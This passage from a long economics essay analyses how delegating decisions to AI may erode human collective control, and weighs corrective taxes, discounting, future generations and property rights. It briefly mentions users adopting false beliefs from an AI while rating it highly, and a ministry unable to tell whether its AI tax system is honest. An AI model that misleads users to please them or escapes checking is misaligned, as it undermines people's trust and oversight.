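and the correcting tax rises from 0.27 to 0.37. Merging the ten firms into one no longer solves the problem. A monopolist would take account of all the industry's lost sales and automate 20 per cent of jobs, but it would ignore the public's loss of control just as ten competitors do. The figure of 0.1 is invented.

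A related model, in *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026), includes political power directly. Firms again automate without considering their combined effect, which here is greater inequality between workers and owners of capital. That inequality makes a successful revolt more likely, so each firm's automation endangers all the other owners, and a state that represents owners has a reason to step in.

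Such a state can limit automation, redistribute income to workers or repress political action. It prefers repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or the country has very little capital. Repression also makes more automation safe for the owners, and as capital grows, the incentives for both repression and automation increase. The result holds even if firms can invest in creating new work for people. In a country that starts as a democracy, owners have more reason to support a coup as capital accumulates.

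This theoretical result assumes that owners care only about their own interests and could organise a coup. Many owners of capital also value living in a democracy, and courts, armies and voters may refuse to cooperate. But the model does show that an agreement among the firms would not necessarily protect everyone else. In the layoff model, the firms share an interest in less automation, which also helps workers. In this model, the owners can remove the danger to themselves by taking political power away from the workers, and then automate more than before.

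## Losses that fall on future people

In the example of the million firms, each of 100 million people loses control worth $1,000 a year, but they can all at least complain or vote. If people never regain that control, most of those who go without it will be born later, and they cannot complain or vote while the firms are deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes this as a permanent asymmetry of power, in which living people can set back the interests of remote generations, who cannot do anything to them in return.

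A fisher downstream from the tannery can sue it, boycott it or pay it to stop polluting. Someone born in 2126 cannot sue or boycott the retailer today, or pay it to keep its eight buyers, and she will have inherited whatever arrangements exist by the time she can vote.

Markets give future people some protection when there is an asset to sell. A seventy-year-old may plant olive trees that will take decades to reach full yield, because land with young trees sells for more. But nobody can sell the town's future influence over the retailer in this way. A buyer might even pay less for a firm that local residents can influence.

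### Whether anyone is worse off

An externality is by definition a cost that falls on people. Derek Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, showed why this is hard to apply to the distant future. If your parents had conceived a month earlier or later, they would have had a different child, and you would never have existed. Parfit imagines a community that uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for many more. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, no one alive would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off.

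Widespread delegation would probably also affect which people are born, since it changes where people work and whom they meet. Much smaller changes do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births. A woman in 2226 might complain that she cannot change the institutions she lives under, but she would not have been born without delegation.

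This also undermines the usual test of whether an externality is worth correcting, which is whether a change could leave everyone involved better off. The test requires the same people to exist in both outcomes. *Efficiency and Future Generations* (Broome, 2018) finds that common notions of efficiency fail when the populations differ, and offers a new one that preserves the standard lessons but has a drawback. Comparing the resources that each policy leaves to whoever comes later avoids the problem, but a policy that leaves slightly more resources to twice as many people may leave each of them worse off.

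Parfit's own reply is that an outcome can be bad without being worse for anyone in particular. He compares two medical programmes. The first treats pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child they are carrying. The second advises women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have a different, healthy child. Each programme would mean 1,000 fewer children born disabled every year, but only the first makes particular children better off. Parfit considers the programmes equally worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a loss of control in 2226 matters just as much as it would if the same people would live either way.

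His principle covers only choices that leave the number of people unchanged, and delegation might also change that number, for instance by altering family incomes. Broome argues in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations* that policy should not ignore effects on population size. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, some theories that include these effects lead directly to the "repugnant conclusion", that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members live very well.

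Other philosophers appeal to rights. If everyone is entitled to some say over the institutions they live under, earlier generations may wrong a person by leaving her without that say, even if she owes them her existence. Parfit doubts that this is a complete answer, because people can waive their rights. He mentions a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when he was born, and he was glad to be alive. Parfit accepts that not everyone would waive their rights, so the appeal to rights keeps some force.

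Carter, in *Can We Harm Future People?*, argues that the non-identity argument fails if we view moral agents as individuals. This reply might apply to the retailer's purchase. If the retailer alone had kept its buyers, almost everyone born in the next few decades would still have been born, and would have had very slightly more influence, so the purchase does them a little harm. The reply weakens over longer periods, since even one purchase can eventually change who is born.

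These replies are unnecessary if the loss comes soon. A child born in 2026 may live into the next century, and her existence doesn't depend on what firms decide next year. If humans lose collective control when she is thirty, she will be worse off than she would otherwise have been, and her loss will fit the ordinary definition of an externality.

### Whether contentment settles the matter

People who grow up under AI-run institutions may not miss having control. They might find voters' arguments about the budget as quaint as grinding one's own flour seems today. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for cases in which people stop wanting what they cannot have.

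There is a case for taking such people at their word. The preferences of people alive today may also be adaptive, since they may value control only because they grew up with elections. If a later generation is healthy, free in private life and satisfied with its government, it is hard to see why its ancestors' preferences should count for more than its own.

However, contentment is poor evidence if the arrangement itself produced it. Before the First World War, many British women campaigned against votes for women, but hardly anyone now would take the vote away. Institutions that control schooling and news could make people content with almost anything. The study of conversations with Claude found this problem on a small scale, since users who appeared to have adopted a false belief gave above-average ratings.

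Future people's satisfaction would be more convincing if they knew about other ways of running a country and could adopt one. Even then, it would not show that they had kept control, because control depends on what they could change if they came to want something different. Their grandchildren may also be less content. People who find control a burden can give it up later, but people without it may be unable to get it back. This is a reason to keep the choice open, though it does not prove that control is worth the burden.

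### What it is worth to wait

Economists can estimate the value of keeping a choice open. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) helped introduce quasi-option value, the value of what people learn by delaying a decision they cannot reverse. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a country can either preserve or clear for farming. If the country clears the forest and later learns that it held valuable genetic material, it cannot recover that material.

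The same reasoning applies to a ministry that is thinking of handing all its purchasing to AI. Suppose delegation saves $10 million in each of two periods. Once the ministry delegates, it loses the staff who could take the work back. This loss is equally likely to be harmless or to cost the public $36 million in the second period. By then, the ministry will know which is true. The table shows the total result in millions of dollars.

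| Choice | If the loss is harmless | If the loss is harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delegate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delegate at once | 20 | −16 | 2 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 10 | 0 | 5 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares delegating at once with never delegating. It favours delegation, which gains $2 million on average. But waiting gains $5 million, because the ministry then delegates only if it has learned that doing so is harmless. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two choices:

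5 − 2 = $3 million.

The ministry should therefore be willing to pay up to $3 million for the chance to wait, for instance to extend its current contracts.

The result depends on the chance of harm. Below about 38 per cent, the ministry should delegate at once, and above about 56 per cent, the ordinary analysis already rejects immediate delegation. Waiting also has no value if the ministry learns nothing from it. In the second period it would still expect to save $10 million and lose $18 million, so it would never delegate and would forgo the expected gain of $2 million from starting at once.

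This is a serious limitation, because some effects of delegation may appear only where somebody has tried it. A country could let one region delegate while the others wait. It could also spend money to keep delegation reversible. If the ministry delegated at once but kept enough trained staff to take the work back, it would gain $20 million in the harmless case and $10 million in the harmful one, or $15 million on average, before paying those staff. This is better than waiting if keeping the staff costs less than $10 million.

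Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where waiting for better science may avoid unnecessary spending but allows warming to continue. A hospital that waits ten years to adopt a good diagnostic system will lose patients it could have saved.

Estimates of quasi-option value vary widely. The OECD describes research on Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation. In a survey of 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75 per cent of what they would pay on average for the improvement. Nobody can tell from such cases how large the value would be for collective control. A firm will count only the part that benefits the firm itself. The retailer may keep one buyer in case its software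 vendor goes bankrupt, but it has no financial reason to keep options open for the townspeople's grandchildren.

### What a later loss is worth today

Economists usually discount later costs and benefits, so that they count for less than immediate ones. With a yearly discount rate *r*, the value today of $1 in *t* years is

1/(1 + *r*)^*t*.

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, $1 in 100 years is worth about 37 cents today, and at 5 per cent it is worth about three quarters of a cent.

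This difference can reverse a verdict on delegation. Suppose the million firms gain $10 billion a year starting now, while the public loses $100 billion a year starting a century from now, and both continue forever.

| Discount rate | Value today of the gains | Value today of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $1,000 billion | about $3,700 billion |
| 5 per cent | $200 billion | about $15 billion |

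If only the rate changes, delegation in the example looks disastrous at 1 per cent and excellent at 5 per cent. The result changes from unfavourable to favourable at about 2.3 per cent.

Parfit rejects discounting future losses merely because they come later. He points out that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He thinks distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. Later events are often harder to predict, but predictions do not become less reliable by a steady percentage each year.

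A better reason for discounting is that people can invest. A dollar that earns 5 per cent a year becomes about $131 after a century, so a small fund today could pay for a large loss later. However, this works only for losses that money can compensate for. A rich population that cannot change its institutions may be unable to buy back the power to do so. Control may also become more valuable as it becomes scarcer. If the value people place on it grows by 2 per cent a year, a loss valued at $1 now will be valued at about $7 in a century. Even at a discount rate of 5 per cent, that is equivalent to 5.5 cents today, about seven times what it would be without the growth in value.

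### A simulation with assumed rates

How much discounting matters depends on how soon the loss arrives. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* contains a simulation of this. It follows a government's capacity, *C*, to challenge and change the recommendations of AI systems. *D* is the share of decisions that the government delegates. Each year

next year's *C* = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09),

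where the government avoids the last term, 0.09, if it keeps using its capacity. A government that delegates everything and lets its capacity lie idle loses 17 per cent of it a year and has about 6 per cent left after 15 years. In the paper's main scenario, capacity falls below a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting AI decisions postpone this to between 25 and 35 years.

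The two erosion rates, 8 and 9 per cent, are assumptions based on research into subjects such as outsourcing, prison privatisation and fading skills. None of that research measured a government that relies on AI, and the rates follow only loosely from it. One source reports that experts lose 5 to 15 per cent of their skill per month without practice, which would compound to between 46 and 86 per cent a year. The point of no return comes after 40 to 50 years with rates of 3 and 2 per cent, and after 8 to 12 years with both rates at 15 per cent.

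The paper finds that every set of rates leads to the same end, and treats this as a sign of robustness. But its basic equation has no term for hiring or retraining, so capacity can never grow, and any steady delegation must eventually exhaust it. A real government might recruit analysts after a scandal. The paper also cites American federal spending on prevention, which by its count fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The drop might show that crises crowd out long-term planning, but for most of that period governments could not yet delegate much to AI.

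Researchers could check the paper's warning signs now, such as how often officials challenge AI recommendations and how long experts in prevention stay in their jobs. That makes the signs more useful than the simulation, which is not a forecast.

### Officials who speak for later generations

Some countries have tried to give future people a representative. In Wales, a 2015 law requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations, and it created a commissioner to promote this duty. *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, found mixed results after ten years.

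The commissioner's strongest power is to investigate a public body and make recommendations, which the body must respond to but does not have to follow. Commissioners have used this power only twice, although a former commissioner said the threat of it had sometimes been enough. The office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. It depends on ministers to fund investigations, and an accounting rule stops it saving up for them. Several organisations told the committee that nobody had successfully used the law to challenge a public body's decision.

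The office has had some influence. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A year of impact powering change* reports that the office gave expert advice 492 times and that public bodies have accepted or adopted more than half of the recommendations in its 2025 report. *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026), also from the Commissioner, adds that all 13 local public service boards in Wales are now working on climate risk assessments, compared with half before that 2025 report. These are the office's own claims, and several witnesses told the committee that it is hard to show that the law caused any particular decision.

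A commissioner might find it easier to protect future people's control than many of their other interests, because nobody knows what people in 2126 will want to eat or how they will want to live. To protect their control, the commissioner would mainly have to check that they could still change what they inherit, for example by asking whether a ministry could take its work back from AI.

Giving a commissioner for future generations stronger powers can put the office at risk of abolition. Israel's commissioner could delay legislation, and the office lasted only one term. Two researchers told the Welsh committee that the Israeli office's considerable powers had led to its abolition. This is only one case, but living voters and politicians can always close an office whose constituents do not yet exist. The committee recommended that the Welsh Parliament, instead of the government, eventually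 appoint and fund the Welsh commissioner, and it asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. Those changes would make the office harder for ministers to ignore, though a later parliament could still abolish it.

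## Taxing delegation to AI

The Welsh commissioner can only make recommendations, and only to public bodies. A tax also applies to private firms, and it changes what each of them earns by delegating to AI.

Pigou set out the case for such taxes in 1920. To see why his rule sets the tax equal to the harm that one more unit does to others, suppose that a firm earns *B*(*q*) by delegating *q* tasks, and that all firms together delegate *Q* tasks, which costs other people *H*(*Q*). Write *B*′ and *H*′ for the gain and the harm from one more task. A firm that pays nothing for the harm goes on delegating until another task would earn it nothing:

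*B*′(*q*) = 0.

For the firm and everyone else together, the best place to stop comes earlier, where another task earns the firm exactly what it costs other people:

*B*′(*q*) = *H*′(*Q*).

If the firm owes a tax of *t* on each task, it stops where *B*′(*q*) = *t*. It therefore stops in the right place if

*t* = *H*′(*Q*),

with the harm measured at the best level of delegation, which may differ from today's. If delegation also brings outsiders benefits that they do not pay for, the government subtracts these from the harm first. When every task does the same harm, the government needs to know only that harm, and can leave each firm to judge its own gain.

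In the example of the million firms, one delegation costs the public $100,000 a year, so the tax is $100,000 a year. Each firm gains only $10,000 by delegating, so none would do it, and the tax has the same effect as a ban. A tax and a ban have different effects when some firms gain more than others, as in the table, where the total gain is still $10 billion.

| Number of firms | Gain from delegating, each | Choice under a tax of $100,000 |
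|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | $6,000 | Keep their staff |
| 90,000 | $20,000 | Keep their staff |
| 10,000 | $280,000 | Delegate and pay the tax |

The 10,000 firms that still delegate gain $2.8 billion before tax and cause $1 billion of harm, so society is $1.8 billion better off than under a ban. Without a tax, it would be $90 billion worse off than under a ban. The tax also raises $1 billion, or $10 for each of the 100 million people, which is what each of them loses when 10,000 firms delegate.

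### Existing taxes favour software

American taxes push firms towards delegation. According to RAND's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, an employer owes 7.65 cents in payroll tax on each dollar of wages, up to a cap, but no such tax on software. Suppose the retailer can employ a buyer for $50,000 or rent an agent for $52,000. Payroll tax raises the cost of the buyer to $53,825, which makes the agent cheaper.

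Rules on investment have a similar effect. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) compare a company that buys a machine for $500,000 with one that pays an employee the same amount over ten years. The first can deduct the whole sum from its taxable profit immediately, while the second deducts it year by year. At the American corporate rate of 21 per cent, both eventually save $105,000, but the first company gets the full saving at once. A retailer that rents its AI agent deducts the fee as it pays, just as it would a wage, so this rule helps it only if cheaper data centres lead to lower fees.

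Economists disagree about how large the overall bias is, and the Cato Institute (2026) rejects the claim that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labour. RAND suggests replacing the employer's payroll tax with a higher tax on profits, which would roughly double the effective tax rate on business income. This change would stop the tax system from penalising the retailer for employing a buyer, but the retailer would still pay nothing for the influence other people lose.

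### What a government could tax

No instrument measures lost control, so a government would have to tax something related to it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three tests for the base of a corrective tax, meaning the thing taxed: it should follow the harm closely, officials should be able to verify it from records, and the taxpayer should be able to reduce it. The table applies these tests to lost control.

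| Tax base | Can officials verify it? | How closely does it follow lost control? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Fairly easily, from vendors' bills | Poorly, because the amount of text says little about what a firm has handed over |
| Computing power | Fairly easily, at large data centres | Poorly, because the same chips serve harmless and harmful uses |
| Profits | Yes, but companies can shift them abroad | Hardly at all |
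| Automated tasks | Only in simple cases | Best of the four, though some tasks matter far more than others |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and vendors already count them to bill their customers. But each developer defines its own tokens, so the same question can have different token counts in ChatGPT and Claude. Wamhoff and colleagues observe that if Congress taxed tokens, the taxed companies would control the measurement. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin raises the same difficulty in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, and also doubts that anyone could say what counts as one robot.

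Even a perfect count of tokens would be a poor measure of how much control people give up to AI. Translating a long manual might take 200,000 tokens, while choosing one of five job applicants might take 10,000. The translation would be taxed twenty times as much, although it leaves every decision with the people who read the manual. A firm that delegates hiring to AI gives up decisions that shape people's lives, and its managers may lose the experience they would need to take hiring back.

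A tax on computing power has some support as a way to slow automation. The economist Simon Johnson has called it a sensible lever to consider, according to the Cato Institute. But training a large model does not by itself take a decision away from anyone, and a hospital may use that model to help its doctors read scans. A small program that rejects job applicants could run on a laptop and escape the tax. Gordon and Patel also argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax on training would discourage work that improves models, and that the tax base would shrink as training became more efficient.

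Profits are the least suitable tax base for discouraging delegation, because taxing them doesn't change which choice is most profitable, as the layoff model showed. A profits tax would also currently collect nothing from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), are not profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax.

A tax on automated tasks would come closest to taxing the harm itself, but those tasks are hard to identify. If a call centre replaces its staff with chatbots, officials can see roughly what has happened. Wamhoff and colleagues contrast this with a law firm that adopts AI and hires fewer junior lawyers over the following years, where the change is harder to see. A new company that never employed anyone would have no replaced jobs to tax, so it could undercut an older rival that was taxed for replacing its staff. Congress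 could avoid this by listing the kinds of work that people should do and taxing any company that uses machines for that work, but opinions about what to list keep changing.

A narrower tax base might better preserve human control. The government could tax only certain decisions, such as hiring, lending and choosing suppliers, and only when nobody at the firm has the authority and skill to overrule the AI system. Translation would then be untaxed, and a retailer could avoid the tax by keeping one experienced buyer with that authority. Some firms would appoint a person who approved everything, so inspectors would have to test whether that person ever rejected a recommendation, which would cost far more than checking a vendor's bills.

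The government would also have to choose who pays. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on access to outside models could encourage large firms to build their own. If vendors pay the tax and then raise their prices, it can still discourage delegation, because the retailer faces the higher price when it decides what to delegate. But if a vendor charges every customer a little more regardless of how much it delegates, the tax gives customers no reason to keep a person in charge.

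### Taxes that follow revenue or wages

Most economists who write about AI taxes have aims other than preserving human control. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, ask how governments can replace the wage tax revenue they will lose if AI does more of the work. They recommend a tax on the tokens in AI services that consumers buy, such as a chatbot for use at home, with an exemption for businesses, such as a factory that uses AI.

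They exempt businesses partly because taxes on business purchases accumulate. If each firm in a chain of suppliers owes 10 per cent, the later firms pay tax on prices that already include the earlier tax. Korinek and Lockwood also oppose taxes on robots and computing power for now, and compare the latter to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek is an unpaid member of an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis.)

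Under Korinek and Lockwood's token tax, the retailer would pay nothing when it replaced its eight buyers with AI, but a shopper who asked a chatbot for a recipe would pay. This makes sense for a tax meant to raise money, because it leaves firms free to produce in the cheapest way. That reasoning is weaker when a firm's cheapest method harms other people, which is why many governments tax businesses on the fuel they burn. A government could follow Korinek and Lockwood's advice for its general revenue and still charge firms for delegation that does harm.

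Korinek and Lockwood give different advice for a more distant future in which AI systems run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn. Such companies would pay little in wages, serve few human consumers and report little profit, so the usual taxes would raise very little. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments might then tax all the resources these systems accumulate. A tax introduced that late could finance public services, but people would already have lost much of the control that an earlier tax could have protected.

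Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell's paper, which TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell* summarises, starts from the uncertainty about whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly make them more productive. In their model, a fixed policy that suits one case does great damage in the other. They therefore propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidising it when they rise. An independent body would do this by adjusting a national sales tax on AI use, and the rate could go below zero.

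Suppose the rate is two percentage points for every 1 per cent change in real wages. If wages fall by 3 per cent, firms pay a 6 per cent tax on the AI they use. If wages rise by 1 per cent, firms receive a 2 per cent subsidy. Of the policies that Choi and Connell compared, only this kind of rule made people better off in both cases.

Wages are an unreliable measure of control, however. The retailer's eight buyers could all find new jobs at the same pay, and wages would then not reflect any harm. In the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, the price of workers' skill can rise because so few people are learning, and a rule tied to wages might end up subsidising the automation that caused the shortage. A government concerned with control could instead tie the adjustable rate to a different indicator, for example by raising the tax when more hospitals and ministries failed drills in which their staff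 worked for a week without AI.

### What companies and lawmakers have proposed

By October 2026, several surveys had covered AI tax proposals, including Ramzanali's list of 34 and Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026). The table shows the main aims of some prominent American proposals. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes most of the plans in Congress.

| Proposal | What it would tax | Main aim |
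|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy paper, April 2026 | Capital gains, company profits and perhaps automated labour | Revenue and jobs |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Representative Casar) | AI use, by tokens or sales | Jobs |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Senator Sanders) | Half the stock of the largest AI companies, once | Revenue, and some public control |
| Draft plan by Senator Wyden | Receipts of data centre operators | Revenue, mainly for displaced workers |
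| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (Representative Salinas) | Electricity at data centres, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Revenue for housing, clean-up and public works |

OpenAI's paper proposes that governments rely less on payroll taxes and more on capital taxes. City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’* reports that the company would combine this with incentives for firms to retain and retrain workers. OpenAI also wants people to "maintain meaningful agency" over how others use AI systems, which is close to collective control. But nothing in the City AM article suggests that OpenAI intends any tax to serve that goal.

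Greg Casar's bill comes closest to a Pigouvian tax on lost jobs. Casar wrote in The American Prospect that he wanted to slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, he said the bill would tax tokens or sales revenue, whichever is higher, to stop companies from redefining tokens. According to PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, the rates would be 2 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for transactions when unemployment is 5 per cent or lower, and would rise with unemployment above that level.

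These opening rates would hardly affect the retailer. If it saved $300,000 a year by using an agent that cost $60,000, a 3 per cent tax on the agent would come to $1,800. Casar intends the rate to start low because his bill responds to mass unemployment, which has not happened. But a town could lose much of its influence over local firms even if everyone in it still had a job.

The Sanders bill is the only one in the table that would give the public a direct say. The companies would pay the tax in shares, which a public fund would hold. Whether such ownership restores control is a question about property rights, discussed in the next section. Ramzanali also points out that governments have long used taxes to check concentrated economic and political power. That aim concerns how people share control more than how much they have in total.

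Faivre and Cen describe eight kinds of harm from AI, from water use to catastrophic accidents, but they do not include the gradual loss of control to products that work well. The loss of control in their catastrophic category refers to AI systems that turn against humanity.

A tax also cannot be equally effective at raising revenue and reducing delegation. Gordon and Patel observe that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base. In the example with unequal gains, a tax of just under $6,000 would raise almost $6 billion a year, more than any other rate, but would not stop any firm from delegating. Raising it to $100,000 would prevent 99 per cent of the delegation and cut revenue to $1 billion. A finance minister would therefore want a much lower rate than a minister responsible for protecting public influence.

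### Setting a rate without measuring the harm

These calculations assume that the government knows how much harm each delegation does. Suppose it believes the cost to the public is either $5,000 or $100,000 per delegation, but does not know which. If it sets the tax at $5,000 and the true figure is $100,000, all one million firms delegate, and society ends up $91.8 billion a year worse off than with the correct tax. If it sets the tax at $100,000 and the true figure is $5,000, 990,000 firms give up worthwhile delegation, at a cost of $2.25 billion.

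With these numbers, the higher tax is the better bet unless the harm has less than about a 2.4 per cent chance of being large. The rate does not have to be exact, since any tax between $20,000 and $280,000 would stop the same firms. But the figures are invented. Some of those 990,000 delegations might also involve clinics whose patients would live longer, and a clinic's profit of $6,000 could easily leave out that benefit.

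Raghuram Rajan, in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), suggests setting a token tax low at first and raising it gradually with experience. This suits a tax meant to protect jobs, because statisticians publish employment figures every month. But a loss of control may take decades to become visible, and by then people may no longer be able to reverse it. A government worried about this might start with a high tax on delegating a few important decisions to AI, and lower it if firms could still return the work to people.

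The government could also set the tax to reach a chosen target instead of estimating the harm. For instance, it could raise the tax until nine in ten hospitals could manage for a week without their AI systems. Officials could check whether hospitals met the target without putting a dollar value on control, but politicians would still have to justify choosing nine in ten.

Faivre and Cen argue that privacy and freedom from discrimination may be unsuitable for taxation, because a tax implies that a firm may violate them as long as it pays. The same objection applies to parts of collective control. No democracy would let a company cancel a thousand votes for a fee, however large. A tax is easier to defend when it applies to influence that people never held as a right, such as the buyers' chance to argue with their manager.

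### Harm that jumps at a threshold

Pigou's rule works well when each delegation does some harm, but badly in the version of the example in which the public loses nothing until 600,000 firms have delegated and then loses $100 billion a year. Under the rule, the first 599,999 firms would pay no tax, the next one would pay $100 billion, and the rest would pay nothing.

A single tax rate cannot produce this result if every firm gains $10,000 from delegating, because all the firms will delegate if the tax is below that amount and none will if it is above. The government could instead announce an enormous charge for the 600,000th firm, but it would have to know the threshold and count the firms that delegate. Such a charge would amount to a cap, which a later section discusses. If the government knew only that the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere between one and a million, it could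 charge each firm the expected harm of $100,000. No firm would then delegate, which would remove any risk of the $100 billion loss but forgo almost $6 billion in safe gains.

Pigou's rule works worst after firms have crossed the threshold. One more delegation then does no further damage, so the tax under the rule is zero, even though this is when people have lost the most. A tax slightly above $10,000 on every firm that delegated would lead all of them to return the work to people. The firms would give up $10 billion a year, and the public would regain control worth $100 billion, provided that enough people could still do the work. To find this tax, the government has to compare entire outcomes, not just the effect of one more delegation.

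### Activity that moves abroad

Companies can avoid a tax by moving whatever it applies to, and a data centre is especially easy to move before it is built. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation, a research group, warned that the Wyden plan and a similar bill by Senator Mark Warner would not apply to data centres outside the United States and so might drive investment overseas.

The location of the computers hardly affects how much control people lose. If the retailer's agent runs on a server in Iceland, the townspeople lose as much influence as if it ran next door. A tax on the retailer for the decisions it delegates would apply in both cases, and the retailer cannot easily move its shops to avoid it. Faivre and Cen similarly note that companies find consumption harder to relocate than computing. However, the authorities would need information about foreign vendors. Rajan says payments to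 these vendors are harder to track, but he thinks the problem can be solved.

Foreign competitors are a bigger difficulty. Suppose an online shop abroad delegates everything to AI, pays no tax on it and sells to the same customers for less. The retailer may lose sales to it, and the townspeople have even less influence over a foreign shop than over their local one. Their government could tax foreign sellers' delegation too, as some governments charge for the carbon emissions of imported goods. But it would have to find out how a foreign company makes its decisions, which is much harder than estimating the emissions from a tonne of steel.

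### When the state also relies on AI

A government that taxed its own delegation to AI would mostly be moving money between its own accounts. If the finance ministry replaced its budget analysts with AI and paid a million dollars in tax, the money would go to the treasury. The tax could still influence the ministry if its budget were fixed and it could spend the tax it avoided by keeping its analysts. But the government could raise that budget to cover the tax.

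A government's dependence on AI may also affect how it taxes everyone else. A ministry without its own analysts would need an AI system to estimate the harm from delegation, choose a rate and check firms' returns. The system might do this honestly and well, but nobody at the ministry could tell if it did not. Even a human expert could find it awkward to recommend a tax that would raise their own department's costs.

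Lobbying could weaken the tax long before that point. Faivre and Cen point out that AI companies are rich and technically skilled, while the people who would benefit from a tax are scattered. They cite evidence that companies that lobby more tend to pay lower effective tax rates. If the firms in the example persuaded the government to cut the tax from $100,000 to $5,000, their combined after-tax earnings would rise by $3.2 billion a year.

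An independent rate-setter like the one in Choi and Connell's plan might resist some of this pressure. To preserve human control, its members should be able to do their work without the AI systems they tax. The law could therefore require it to keep human auditors and publish its calculations. It would also help to start early, while ministries still have staff who can question the figures.

### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

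Even a well-run tax could weaken people's influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that relies on tax revenue from AI has less reason to represent its citizens than one that depends on taxing their work.

Governments in rich countries currently depend heavily on taxing people's work. Labour taxes supply about two thirds of American federal revenue by RAND's count and three quarters by Korinek and Lockwood's. An *Economist* article that Mint reprinted puts the average among the mostly rich countries of the OECD at about half. If a government collects $65 of every $100 in revenue from labour, and neglect of public health reduces people's earnings and the tax on them by a tenth, the government loses $6.50. If it collected only $10 of every $100 from labour, the same neglect would cost it $1.

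Revenue could also give the state a reason to want more delegation. A government that collected almost $6 billion from a tax of just under $6,000 would lose $5 billion a year by raising the tax to the level that protected the public. A government that taxes cigarettes to discourage smoking faces the same conflict if it comes to rely on the money.

This argument applies mainly to taxes that raise a lot of money. A tax that prevents most harmful delegation keeps people in work, so the state still depends on taxing their wages. Refusing to tax AI would not preserve that dependence. If companies replace most workers anyway, revenue from taxes on wages will fall whether or not the government taxes the companies, and an untaxed AI industry would have even more money to spend on influencing politicians.

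Korinek and Lockwood's consumption taxes raise money only when people can afford to buy things, so they give the state a financial interest in people's prosperity as long as people spend what they earn or receive from investments. If the state itself provides people's income, it has no such interest, because a government that pays someone $100 and collects $20 when they spend it is still $80 poorer.

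One response is to pay the revenue directly to households. OpenAI has proposed a public fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and distribute the returns to citizens. The Next Web (2026) compares it to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. If the state had to give away all its income from AI, it would have to ask people for money to run the government, much as English kings had to summon parliaments to get money for wars. People would also notice a smaller payment at once, whereas few notice when a ministry stops needing their work.

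Such payments have drawbacks. A legislature that can create a dividend can also reduce it, and recipients with no other income could not threaten to strike. Dividends may also make voters favor delegation, because people would notice the payment more easily than the loss of control. If the government shared out the $6 billion, each person would receive about $60 a year and lose control worth $1,000.

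The government could instead spend the money on making sure people can still take work back from AI. The $1 billion from the higher tax would pay for 10,000 inspectors, analysts and teachers at $100,000 each. They could test whether firms and ministries could still manage without their AI systems, and train staff at those that couldn't. That would leave no money for dividends to the public, and the jobs would be an obvious target for the next government that wanted to cut spending.

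## Property rights in human influence

One reason to give people property in the AI economy, instead of relying on officials to protect them, is that property is usually harder to take away. A new government can cut a tax or dismiss inspectors in its first budget, but if it tries to take something people own, they will notice and can go to court. Whether such property would preserve their influence depends on what they own and whether they can sell it.

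### How ownership can remove an external cost

In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) explains the idea with the history of hunting around Quebec. When anyone could hunt anywhere, a hunter who spared an animal mostly left it for somebody else. This mattered little while families hunted for their own needs. Then the fur trade made pelts far more valuable, and people hunted much more. By the early eighteenth century, groups near Quebec were dividing the forest into areas about two leagues square, and an account from 1723 describes them marking trees with their crests. A family with its own territory had a reason to spare animals, because it could expect to catch them later.

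Demsetz concludes that people create property rights when the gains outweigh the costs. No comparable system of hunting territories developed on the southwestern plains, where the animals wandered too widely for boundaries to be much use. The evidence is mainly a correlation between early centres of the fur trade and early hunting territories, and Demsetz says a rigorous test would need much more.

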